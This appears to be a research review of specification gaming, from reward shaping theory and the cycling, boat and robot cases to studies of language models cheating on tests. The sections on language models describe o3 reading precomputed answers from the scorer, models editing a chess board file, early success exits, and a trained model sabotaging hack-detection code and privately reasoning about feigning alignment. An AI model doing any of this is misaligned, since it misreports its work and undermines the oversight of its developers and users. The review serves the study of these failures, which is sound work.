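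For example, suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The function f(x) = −sin²(10πx) is 0 at every one of those points and −1 halfway between them, so it passes although it is negative almost everywhere. With twice as many intervals, the verifier would reject this function but accept −sin²(20πx), and it would take about twice as long to run.

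It can be better to restrict the candidates. If a function must be constant within each of ten intervals, ten values describe it completely and the verifier can check them all. One of the 67 problems concerns nonnegative functions, and an earlier numerical search on it used functions that were constant on short intervals. The restriction rules out smooth functions that might do slightly better, but any result that passes is valid.

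Rounding causes a related difficulty in another of the problems, which concerns polygons where certain distances between corners are equal. Computers store most distances only approximately, so a verifier has to accept distances that are nearly equal. If it allows a difference of one millionth, a search could place several corners less than a millionth apart, and their distances to any other point would then count as equal. A rule that corners must be well separated would exclude this answer, but the person writing the verifier has to think of adding that rule.

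A tolerant score can also be useful. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues scored candidates by the distances between cylinders rather than by the number of touching pairs. This gave credit for near misses, and the search was faster and more successful. Thompson's integrator had helped his tone-detecting circuit in the same way. A sensible compromise is to guide the search with a tolerant score and apply an exact test to the final answer.

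For some problems, the exact test was a proof. A Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how small such a set can be. Georgiev and colleagues looked for Kakeya sets in finite grids whose width is a prime number, p. They scored each construction on many large primes, but testing a finite number of primes cannot prove that a construction works for every prime.

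In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The construction uses at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points, so for p = 5 it uses at most 53 of the 125. For promising constructions, the researchers asked another Google system, Deep Think, to derive and prove a formula for the size, and they compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. When they wanted to be certain, they used a third system, AlphaProof, to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

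This was the strictest test in any of these cases, but it worked only for fairly simple proofs. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves, which were too difficult for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes. The mathematicians had to check the proof by hand, as they did in five dimensions. Google Research's *AI as a research partner*, which discusses a separate project that used AlphaEvolve, also distinguishes results a computer can confirm on its own from those an expert must certify.

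## Learning agents that earned reward without doing the task

In 1998, a simulated cyclist at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen earned rewards for riding towards a goal and learned to ride in circles. Reinforcement learning agents often receive small rewards on the way to completing a task, and this one had found a reward it could collect repeatedly. A year later, three researchers proved which intermediate rewards a designer can safely add to a task. Their theorem does not help when the reward for the task itself is wrong, as it was for a boat that scored points without finishing its race, and as it often is for language models that pass programming tests by cheating.

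### The bicycle that circled its starting point

Jette Randløv, a doctoral student, and her supervisor Preben Alstrøm first trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright. Randløv (1998) describes this stage in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). At each time step, the agent received the bicycle's tilt, the speed and acceleration of the tilt, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. Its only feedback was a punishment when the bicycle fell over.

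A fall may result from a mistake several steps earlier, so the program kept a record of its recent choices and assigned most of the blame to the latest ones. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres. Agents needed about 500 attempts on average to learn to balance for 1,000 seconds.

The next task was to ride to a goal 1,000 metres away. A reward only on arrival would have taught the agent very little, because a beginner almost never rides a kilometre in the right direction by chance. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) therefore used shaping, a method from behavioural psychology that rewards steps towards the desired behaviour. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. "Such behavior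 was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function," they wrote (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

To calculate the reward for one lap, suppose the agent earns 1 point for every metre it moves closer to the goal and nothing for moving away (these amounts are invented). It rides a circle of radius 30 metres, centred 1,000 metres from the goal, and starts at the point on the circle farthest from the goal.

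| Part of the lap | Distance to goal at the end | Points, no charge for moving away | Points, equal charge for moving away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,030.0 m | | |
| First quarter | 1,000.4 m | +29.6 | +29.6 |
| Second quarter | 970.0 m | +30.4 | +30.4 |
| Third quarter | 1,000.4 m | 0 | −30.4 |
| Fourth quarter | 1,030.0 m | 0 | −29.6 |
| Whole lap | | +60 | 0 |

A lap of radius r earns 2r points. Riding straight from the centre of the circle to the goal earns 1,000 points, once. At 60 points a lap, the circling agent passes that total during its 17th lap and can keep earning until the trial ends. The charge for each metre in the wrong direction has to match the reward exactly, because a charge of half a point would still leave the agent 30 points a lap.

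The sum leaves out discounting. Most learning agents value later rewards less, multiplying a reward by a number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. With the invented figures, the straight ride is still the better policy if a reward loses half its value over less than about 1.8 kilometres of riding. So circling may not have been the best policy even under the faulty reward. It may just have been the easiest to learn, because a circle always earns some reward and, as Randløv and Alstrøm point out, circles of a certain radius are physically very stable on a bicycle.

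About 20 years later, other researchers trained a single agent to steer a bicycle to a target without falling. They used newer learning algorithms and no shaping.

### Payments that cancel around a loop

Klassen gives a smaller version of the problem. A bicycle moves along a row of four positions and loses 1 point for each move. Moving from the last position to the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal within the row. A move forwards then earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each round trip earns 1. Without discounting, the agent can always earn more by making another round trip, so it should never finish.

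Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add guidance without causing this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s. A state is the agent's whole situation, such as the position and speed of the bicycle. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its normal reward plus this payment:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

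If the discount factor γ is 1, the shaping reward is the change in potential. An agent gains the difference when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses the same amount when it returns.

Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted payments are:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The terms in Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) cancel, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). In general, n steps give γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), so the states in between don't affect the total. If γ = 1 and the route ends where it began, the total is zero. If Φ for the bicycle is minus the distance to the goal in metres, the rewards are those in the last column of the table, and a lap of any shape earns a total of zero.

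In Klassen's row of positions, the potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal's potential is also 9. A move forwards still earns 2 points, but a move back now loses 4. A round trip therefore loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

With discounting, an agent can earn points for standing still without gaining an advantage over one that rides to the goal. If γ = 0.99, an agent that stands still 1,000 metres from the goal receives 0.99 × (−1,000) + 1,000, or 10 points, at every step. Over unlimited time, its discounted total is 10/(1 − 0.99), or 1,000 points. An agent that rides from there to the goal also collects a discounted total of 1,000 points under this formula, so any difference between their overall scores comes from the reward for the task itself.

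### What the theorem guarantees

The proof is short. Let Q(s, a) be the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. Because the intermediate potentials cancel, the added payments change this total to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action available in that state, so the best action does not change. Any optimal policy for the altered task is therefore optimal for the original one, and vice versa. Klassen adds that the same subtraction applies to every policy, including imperfect ones, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is nearly optimal without it.

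Without discounting, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reach a final state, where rewards stop, and that the potential there be zero. Only differences in potential matter in this case, so subtracting 9 from every potential in Klassen's row is enough to meet the zero-potential condition. A bicycle that could circle forever might never reach a final state, but a time limit would ensure that it did, and the theorem would then apply if the state included the time remaining.

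Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a designer knows nothing else about the environment, only potential-based added rewards are certain to preserve the optimal policy. Any other kind changes the optimal policy in some environment, though a simple bonus may still do no harm in the one the designer actually has.

Shaping is only worthwhile if it also speeds up learning. Ng and colleagues tested it on a square grid where an agent had to travel from one corner to the opposite one and lost 1 point per step. Each attempted move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They estimated the number of steps still needed by dividing the remaining distance by 0.8, and used the negative of that number as the potential. On a 10-by-10 grid, the starting corner is 18 moves from the goal, so its potential is −22.5. Agents learned faster with this shaping than without it,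 even when all the potentials were halved.

In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential depended on how many flags it had collected:

Φ = −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) × t

Here n is the number of flags collected so far and t is the estimated number of steps for the whole journey. If t is 40, the potential rises from −36 with no flags to −28 with one, and by another 8 for each further flag. The agent earns a reward for each new flag but can't earn it again by walking back to an old one, because that does not change n.

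### What it leaves open

The theorem guarantees that the best policy under the original reward remains the best, whether or not the designer wanted it. In the corridor example that opens this report, the single lamp above the sensor would still be the best arrangement after potential-based rewards were added.

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) reported a fault of this kind in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. They trained a simulated robot arm to stack one toy brick on another, and part of the reward depended on the height of the upper brick's bottom face. The agent turned that brick upside down, which raised the face by the height of the brick without any lifting. Because the fault was in the choice of reference point, adding a potential to the reward would not have corrected it, and the researchers needed to measure something else.

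A poor potential can also slow learning. If a designer gives high values to a dead end, the agent may explore it for a long time before learning that it leads nowhere. The optimal policy is unchanged, but training may end before the agent finds it. A perfect potential would equal the total reward the agent can expect from each state under the best policy. It would make learning easy, but a designer who could calculate it would have little need for a learning agent.

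### The robot that reversed along its path

A potential also has to be measurable. In *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew (2004) ran Sarsa, the learning algorithm Randløv and Alstrøm had also used, on board a small Lego robot. One task was to stay on a marked path. The robot could go forward, turn left or turn right, so it seemed that it would have to follow the path around its bends.

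One robot learned to zigzag slowly backwards by alternating two of its three actions. It would drive along the straight first part of the path, reverse to the beginning and start again. None of the actions was called "back", but on a robot with a motor for each side, a turn can involve running one wheel backwards. If the turns worked that way, a left turn followed by a right turn would leave the robot facing the same direction as before, but slightly further back.

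The robot earned as much reward for staying on the path in the straight section as anywhere else, and it was most likely to lose the line on the bends. The straight section was therefore the safest place to collect reward, much as the circle was for the bicycle.

The natural fix would have been to use distance along the path as a potential, so that reversing would cancel the reward for advancing. But the robot's sensors were too limited to measure this distance. The fix used instead was a bonus for choosing the forward action. The bonus makes zigzagging less rewarding, because a zigzagging robot spends most of its time turning. It also rewards a motor command instead of progress, so it works only when the command moves the robot along the path. A robot pushing against an obstacle would still earn the bonus.

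### The boat in the lagoon

The best-known case involves CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other racers. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect success in the race and included the game in an internal set of tests for learning agents.

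One agent found an isolated lagoon containing three targets that reappeared some time after a boat knocked them over. It learned to turn in a large circle and hit each one just as it came back. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. OpenAI says its score was also higher than a player could get by completing the course normally.

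Krakovna and colleagues (DeepMind, 2020) treat the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. The comparison with the bicycle is apt, since both agents circled to collect the same reward again. But a shaping reward supplements a reward for the task itself, and by OpenAI's account the targets were the only reward. If the designers had replaced them with rewards that sum to zero around every loop, the agent would have had no reason to prefer one policy to another.

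A full repair also needs a reward for finishing. Suppose finishing earns 100 points and the potential is −50 times the fraction of the course remaining. The boat then earns 150 points for completing the race and nothing for circling in the lagoon. The game's score would not work as the potential. The boat would still earn points for each target it hit, but the potential must be zero once the race is over, so the last step would subtract all those points.

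OpenAI suggested several alternatives to writing a reward by hand. An agent could imitate human players, most of whom try to finish the race. It could learn what racing games usually reward by training on many of them, although it might then apply an assumption from one game to another where it is false. People could also judge the agent's behavior, and OpenAI thought a very small amount of this feedback might have kept the boat out of the lagoon.

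A person watching the boat would probably have noticed the problem, but human judgment is less reliable when the wrong behaviour looks right. In 2017 OpenAI described a simulated robot that learned to grasp objects from human judgments. It placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Its reward depended on how the grasp looked to a person from a single camera angle.

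A human veto can fail too. Agents that learn to play Road Runner, another computer game, often let themselves be killed near the end of the first level because repeating it earns more than moving on. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues trained a neural network on human decisions to block such moves. The agent learned to get itself killed in the top right corner of the screen, where the blocker made mistakes.

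### How often language models game their tests

Developers now train language models on programming tasks with reinforcement learning, often rewarding code that passes a set of tests. People who later use these models to write code also judge it by tests. Exploits are common in evolved kernels, and several studies have measured how often particular models cheat on other kinds of task.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined OpenAI's model o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). On RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research problems, o3 cheated in 39 of 128 runs, or 30%. On HCAST, a larger and more varied set of mostly software tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087, or 0.7%. METR thought the gap arose mainly because RE-Bench lets the model see how the scoring works. In one task, o3 had to write a faster program for a graphics processor. It wrote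 one that searched the running test code for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned that answer.

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) told language models to win against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than the models, and gave them a command line on the computer that ran the game. Some models altered the file that stored the position of the pieces. In the results published in February 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of games and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%. Older models such as GPT-4o tried only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. The instruction to win did not mention fair play, but few people who gave it would accept a win achieved by rearranging the board.

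*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes most of this doubt by making honest success impossible. It takes existing programming tasks and changes the tests to contradict the written instructions. If the instructions ask for a function that adds two numbers, for example, a test might require 2 + 3 to equal 6. Code that follows the instructions fails, so a model that passes has usually made an exception for that test, edited the test or interfered with the comparison. On one version built from real software problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks.

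A programmer might reasonably treat a test as a correction to the instructions, so the wording of the prompt matters. On a set of short, self-contained problems, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's pass rate from the great majority of tasks to about 1%. It helped much less on the larger software problems. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated the cheating but also made legitimate work harder for the models, since programmers use test results to find their mistakes.

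These percentages can't be combined into a general rate of cheating. In *ImpossibleBench* a model can pass only by departing from the instructions, whereas RE-Bench tasks have honest solutions, and the chess opponent was almost unbeatable. But the results show how much the rate depends on the instructions, access to the scorer and the difficulty of succeeding honestly.

Cheating can also distort measurements of ability. METR's time horizon for a model is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scores runs in which the model cheated. A model that completes four of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on three and fails three has a success rate of 40% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success.

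| Treatment of the three cheating runs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| Leave out | 4 of 7, or 57% |
| Count as successes | 7 of 10, or 70% |

At 40%, the model's horizon is shorter than these tasks, and at 57% or 70% it is longer. The collection has few very long tasks, so a handful of runs can change the estimate greatly, and here the highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure gives the lowest estimate and seems the most sensible choice for someone who needs the work done. That estimate may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. METR did not consider the estimates robust, and it regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

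### Do the models recognise that it is unwanted?

METR asked o3 whether this kind of behaviour matched what the user wanted, and o3's answer was no in all ten trials. Asking it to solve a task by the intended method made little difference to how often it cheated.

Misunderstanding the user's wishes is therefore a poor explanation for o3's cheating. Eurisko's H59 and Randløv's cyclist had no information about their designers' aims beyond the score, but o3 could describe the aim correctly when asked. Its answers do not show that it considered the aim while cheating, because a model may make the right judgment in reply to a question without using that judgment while writing code. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had the same difficulty when they studied what reasoning models wrote about the gap between score and aim.

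A model's actions can provide useful evidence when its answers do not. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated the incident and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tests also becomes worse in other ways. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took a model that had learned only to predict text and trained it further on documents describing ways to cheat. They then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick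 was to make a program exit with a success signal before any test could fail.

The model learned the tricks, and at about the same point in training it began to do sharply worse on separate tests of misconduct, although it had never been rewarded for the behaviour those tests measured. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the work in 12% of attempts. About half of its responses to simple questions about its goals included private reasoning about pretending to share its developers' aims.

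After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some agentic tasks. A developer who tested only conversations could miss this, just as Ofria's isolated test environment failed to catch organisms that copied themselves quickly elsewhere.

The researchers made the effect more likely by supplying descriptions of the tricks and choosing tasks where the tricks would work. The experiment therefore shows that cheating can spread to other misconduct, but not how often this happens in normal training.

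Another fix changed only the instructions during reinforcement learning. The researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, for instance because it would help them find flaws in the tests. The model still cheated at least as much as before, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90%. Since the reward and the tricks were the same, the tricks alone could not have caused the other misconduct. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns from ordinary text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that permission weakens this association.

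## How the stories were passed on and how well the records support them

Recent studies of language models usually report how many runs the researchers checked and how many involved cheating. Most of the older cases reached AI safety researchers as stories, often after several retellings. Some come from papers that anyone can check and others depend on one person's word, but people who repeat the stories rarely say which kind they are repeating.

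### Eurisko's route into AI safety

Lenat described H59 and the Traveller fleets in academic papers, but the stories spread mainly through popular writing. Johnson wrote his 1984 article while on a journalism fellowship and quoted Lenat at length. In 1986 K. Eric Drexler described the tournaments in *Engines of Creation*, a popular book on nanotechnology. Munn and colleagues reproduce his passage, in which the other contestants laugh at Lenat's fleet in both years and then lose to it. Johnson doesn't mention laughter and writes only that the first fleet must have seemed bizarre.

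These accounts are less independent than they look. Drexler quotes Lenat as saying that Eurisko's 1981 win was "made more significant by the fact that" nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The same phrase appears in an abstract about the win that a player copied into the forum thread *Rules and Game Conventions*. Both probably come from one text by Lenat or his group, and Johnson's version comes from an interview with Lenat.

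Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, introduced Eurisko to many of the people who now work on AI safety. In 2008 he wrote that it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. According to *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, he worried that rebuilding it could be dangerous. The post suggests trying to win the same game with publicly known methods instead. This would be a useful test because, if an ordinary search could design an equally good fleet, the wins would be better evidence about the game than about Eurisko.

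The LessWrong wiki calls Eurisko "one of the first recursively self-improving systems" and compares some of its heuristics to viruses. In the wiki's version of H59, the rule assigns itself credit for other heuristics, which matches neither Lenat's account nor Johnson's. The wiki also says that Lenat occasionally removed errors, but he edited the program's heuristics every morning and claimed 60% of the credit for the first win.

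### What happened to Thompson's circuit

Thompson's circuit became widely known through a New Scientist article, *Creatures from primordial silicon* (Davidson 1997). The article got most of the experiment right but miscounted the cells. Thompson's core of 32 cells included the grey ones, which had no route to the output, but Davidson wrote that 32 cells were essential and that a "further five" had no such route. This is probably why Damn Interesting's 2007 retelling gives a total of 37. Davidson also wrote that the circuit stopped working when Thompson disconnected those five, but clamping most of the grey cells had only slightly worsened its performance.

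The claim that the circuit failed everywhere else developed in a similar way. Davidson reported that the best circuit was unreliable in another part of the same chip, but that another circuit from the final generation worked there. Damn Interesting left out the second circuit and wrote that the program "did not work reliably" on other chips. A reader commenting on that article understood this to mean that the design worked on only one individual chip. Thompson and Layzell later reported that the best circuit did perform worse on a second chip. When moved to another part of the first chip, however, it had lost only about 7% of its score.

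Thompson told Davidson in 1997 that he didn't have "the faintest idea how it works". By 1999, he and Layzell had worked out much of the mechanism. The 2007 article still presents the circuit as a mystery and leaves out their explanation. Davidson also stated as fact that the circuit used less than a tenth of the components a human designer would need, although Thompson had no human design to compare it with.

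### The collections by Lehman and Krakovna

Before 2018, researchers who evolved programs mostly told one another such stories in person. Lehman and colleagues say this was partly because researchers saw an exploited bug as an obstacle to the experiment rather than a result, so they fixed it and moved on. The other reason they give is that surprise did not suit the impersonal style of a scientific paper. To collect the stories, the paper's organisers asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes from more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author.

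This method has a clear advantage over retelling because people who took part in the experiments put their names to the accounts. The organisers describe the collection as fact-checked, but others can do little to check an account when the only evidence is a researcher's memory. Robert Feldt co-authored the collection, yet it disagrees with his own papers about where his braking system was installed.

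Lehman and colleagues argue that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise. This is reasonable, but it is a weaker argument for trusting the technical details they report years later. A log or a saved program would be better evidence for those details.

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, posted her public list of examples in the same year. The list gives sources for its entries and accepts suggestions from readers. Some entries come from the Lehman collection. In 2020, she and her colleagues at DeepMind published an article that used a few cases to explain specification gaming and directed readers to the list. A story that appears in the collection, the list and the article may therefore still rest on a single original account.

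### The dispute over AM

Researchers questioned Lenat's accounts while he was still working on Eurisko. In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that AM's results were impressive but its techniques remained obscure. Lenat's publications described a fairly simple program guided by general rules, but the details in his thesis did not always fit that description. Readers could not tell how much of AM's success came from the general rules and how much came from special-purpose code.

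Lenat and Brown replied in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. They attributed much of AM's success to the close fit between mathematics and Lisp. This explanation is plausible, but another researcher would still need an accurate description of the program to test it.

Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, provides some independent evidence. Working at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he partly rebuilt AM and Eurisko from Lenat's descriptions and studied how AM had reached the concept of number. The step depended on a heuristic called CANONIZE. After AM had loosened its test for equality into a test for size, CANONIZE looked for a way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same size would become equal. It replaced every item with the same symbol, T:

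| Original list | Rewritten list |
|---|---|
| (A, B, C) | (T, T, T) |
| (X, Y, Z) | (T, T, T) |
| (A, B) | (T, T) |

Lenat named the rewritten lists "Numbers". Haase points out that AM had produced only lists of Ts, and that Lenat supplied the idea that each list stood for all lists of the same size. CANONIZE, which AM used once, recognised only a handful of simple changes to lists and could do nothing further with its own output.

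Haase's analysis supports the suspicion that AM's most famous step came from a narrow rule and a generous interpretation. The interpretation had some basis, since the lists behave like counting numbers under addition: joining (T, T) to (T, T, T) gives a list of five Ts. Haase also considered some of AM's other heuristics productive, including one that defined a new concept whenever some but not all examples of one concept also belonged to another.

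By his account, that heuristic led AM to prime numbers after the program noticed that some factorisations were pairs. Johnson instead credits the heuristic for looking at extreme cases. Both heuristics may have contributed, but the disagreement illustrates Ritchie and Hanna's complaint, since even this famous discovery has no single clear explanation.

### The source code in the Stanford archive

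For four decades hardly anyone but Lenat could examine Eurisko's code. He had not published it, and when people asked in later years, he said he had kept no copy. White_Flame describes how it was found in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. In his thesis, Lenat names the files that made up AM and jokes that anyone who wants to steal the program should take all of them. White_Flame searched for those names in November 2023, three months after Lenat's death. The search led to SAILDART, an archive of files from the Stanford AI laboratory's computer, which held AM, Eurisko and files related to Traveller. Passwords had protected Lenat's files during his lifetime.

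A programmer who goes by seveno4 then ran Eurisko in a modern version of Interlisp, the Lisp dialect Lenat wrote it in. White_Flame quotes the report that it ran "with almost no changes". The public copy of the program comes with instructions for loading and starting it, but they don't describe any discoveries or fleets.

A running copy shows that Eurisko existed as a working program, but its reported discoveries are harder to confirm. Eurisko changed itself as it ran, so rules such as H59 would have been in the computer's saved memory and not necessarily in the files Lenat had written. A programmer who later worked with Lenat recalled that he had kept a memory image going for about three years on a machine at Xerox's research centre, and doubted that any backup survived. A rerun would also lack Lenat's daily editing. If it failed to produce a winning fleet, that would not show that the original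 had failed, though a success would be strong evidence in Eurisko's favour.

The archive also contains *Overview of EURISKO*, a March 1981 draft by Lenat's colleague Greiner. Much of it describes what Eurisko was meant to become, including a long conversation between the program and a chip designer that Greiner labels imaginary. He writes that the user was then "responsible for performing almost all of the significant changes", though he expected the program to take over more of them soon. Lenat began preparing for Traveller only three months later. Eurisko may have improved quickly, but Greiner's statement is a good reason to be cautious about descriptions of it as a system that improved itself without help.

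*Revuew of Doug Lenat's EURISKO Project* (Hayes-Roth, 1983; the misspelling is in Stanford's catalogue) could also help to settle such questions. The three-page report dates from May 1983, when people at Stanford could still watch the program run, and lists Michael Genesereth and Edward Feigenbaum as contributors.

### Records of the Traveller wins

The best record of the 1981 win comes from the game's publisher. In the 1995 mailing-list exchange, Mark Clark reported that issue 10 of *The Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society*, the publisher's magazine, had printed Lenat's fleet on pages 38 and 39. It called the fleet the "most unique" but did not mention a computer. Two other players on the list thought the magazine had never printed the fleet, but Clark gave the number and size of each type of ship. His figures match the fleet list that circulated separately among fans, apart from rounding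 the smallest ships to 100 tons. Another fan, petedavies, later wrote that he also had the magazine's listing. Designers & Dragons' *The Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society v1 Index* notes that the whole run is still on sale, so readers can check the listing themselves.

The magazine supports Lenat's claim that he won with this fleet, but it is not evidence of how he designed it. His title of national champion also needs some qualification, because the blog Hobby Pages lists three national competitions in 1981. Lenat won at Origins in California, Martin Misciagna in New Jersey and Mike Moline in Wisconsin, and there was no play-off between them. The blog gives no source, but the names and places should make its account possible to check.

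The 1982 win has weaker support, because fans have not found a published list of that fleet. The story that damaged ships sank themselves predates Gladwell's 2009 article. Lenat wrote in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983) that a damaged ship fired on itself so as not to reduce the fleet's agility. So he did not invent the detail many years later, though it still depends on his account.

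Other details changed over time. Lenat put the computing time for the fleet at roughly 500 hours in a 1982 paper and at 1,300 in his main paper on Eurisko. Extra runs for the second tournament might explain that increase, but not Gladwell's far higher figure. One player on the 1995 mailing list remembered reading that all the ships in Lenat's fleet were identical, although the published fleet has six types. Another rumour was that the publisher had revised the basic rules for building ships because of Lenat's first win, but petedavies points out that the second edition of those rules came out in 1980, before the tournament.

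### The neural network and the tanks

In another story often told alongside these cases, an army wants a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. Researchers train it on pictures of woods with and without tanks, and it correctly classifies even the pictures they had set aside for testing. It then fails on new photographs. Somebody realises that all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny ones, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

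The kind of failure described in the tank story can happen. Suppose there are 50 dark pictures with tanks and 50 bright ones without. A program that measures only average brightness can classify all 100 correctly. Holding back half of the pictures for testing would not reveal the problem, because brightness is linked to tanks in that half as well. Testing the program on pictures of tanks in sunshine would reveal it.

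But nobody has found a solid source for the experiment. Yudkowsky used the story in a 2008 essay on AI risk and warned in a note that he could not find a first-hand report. The writer Gwern Branwen later collected many versions, the earliest from 1992, along with two related anecdotes from the 1960s. The versions differ on basic details, such as whether the network had learned to detect the weather or the time of day. Branwen concluded the story was probably an urban legend and suspected it had grown out of a question somebody asked at a conference in the 1960s.

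The story of Eurisko's rule H59 is much better supported than the tank story, even though nobody has published the rule's code. Lenat named the rule, gave its score, said how he had discovered its behaviour and published the account within a few years. The tank story has no named researcher, network or set of photographs, so no particular record could confirm or refute it.

### Grading the evidence

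The cases fall into four rough grades.

| Evidence | Examples | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Published with measurements | Thompson's tone detector, Layzell's circuits, the hide-and-seek agents, the studies of cheating by language models | Sometimes the explanation, such as where Layzell's radio signals came from |
| An account by someone who took part | H59, the lifeboat tactic, Feldt's overflow, Ofria's organisms | Exact details, how often it happened and whether it would happen again |
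| Second-hand reports | The laughter at Lenat's fleets, the organisers' reasons for discouraging him | Whether it happened as told |
| No traceable source | The tank story | Whether it happened at all |

The grades apply to individual claims more than to whole cases. Feldt published his simulator's limits and the test results of the programs he evolved, but the overflow story comes from the later collection. Thompson's measurements are in his papers, but the belief that his circuit worked on only one chip came from careless retelling. A popular article can be a good source for what someone said in an interview but a poor source for figures.

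A single experimenter's account can still be good evidence that something is possible, especially when the mechanism is simple. A reader can work through the arithmetic of an overflow or see why an empty list passes a test for sorted order. The tactics Lenat described are harder to verify because they depend on the exact wording of the rules and on referees' decisions in the early 1980s.

### Why the collections cannot give a rate

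Neither collection can show how often a search exploits a flaw in its specification, because nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. The Lehman collection is, in its organisers' words, a "greatest hits" selection. Some of its 32 anecdotes are about good results, such as solutions that exceeded the researchers' hopes or resembled something in nature.

Suppose one laboratory runs 10,000 searches and finds an exploit in 10 of them, while another runs 100 searches and also finds 10. If both submit all their stories, each adds 10 to a collection, although their rates are 0.1% and 10%. If each submits only its funniest story, the collection doesn't show how many exploits they found either. A list can also grow because more people have heard of it, even if the behaviour has not become more common.

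Retelling also favors the better stories. H59, a rule that put its own name on other rules' discoveries, is famous, while H12′, a faulty rule that wasted a little computing time and that Eurisko removed by itself, is not. This selection usually makes searches seem more cunning than they generally are.

Undetected cases bias the count downward. Krčah found the creature on its long pole only because he watched it move, and an experimenter who looked only at the score might have reported a record jump. To estimate a rate, researchers have to choose a set of runs in advance and inspect all of them, as METR did with o3's 128 runs on RE-Bench. Even then, the rate applies only to those tasks and the kinds of cheating the inspectors could recognise.

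## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The collected cases cannot be used to estimate how often unintended solutions occur, but they fall into four kinds, each of which needs a different fix. A specification can fail because the score measures the wrong quantity, because the tests cover too narrow a range of conditions, because the surroundings contain something useful that the designer overlooked, or because the candidate can interfere with the scorer.

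### Four places where a specification can fail

| Where it failed | Case | How people noticed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity | Sims's tall creatures fell over instead of walking | The fall was visible in the simulation | Let creatures settle before measuring speed |
| Wrong quantity | Krčah's creature on a pole somersaulted instead of jumping | Scores rose almost tenfold, so he watched it | Not recorded |
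| Wrong quantity | Randløv's cyclist rode in circles | The path it took | Theory published a year later gave a general remedy |
| Wrong quantity | GenProg returned an empty list instead of a sorted one | Not recorded | A new score or a ban on the behaviour |
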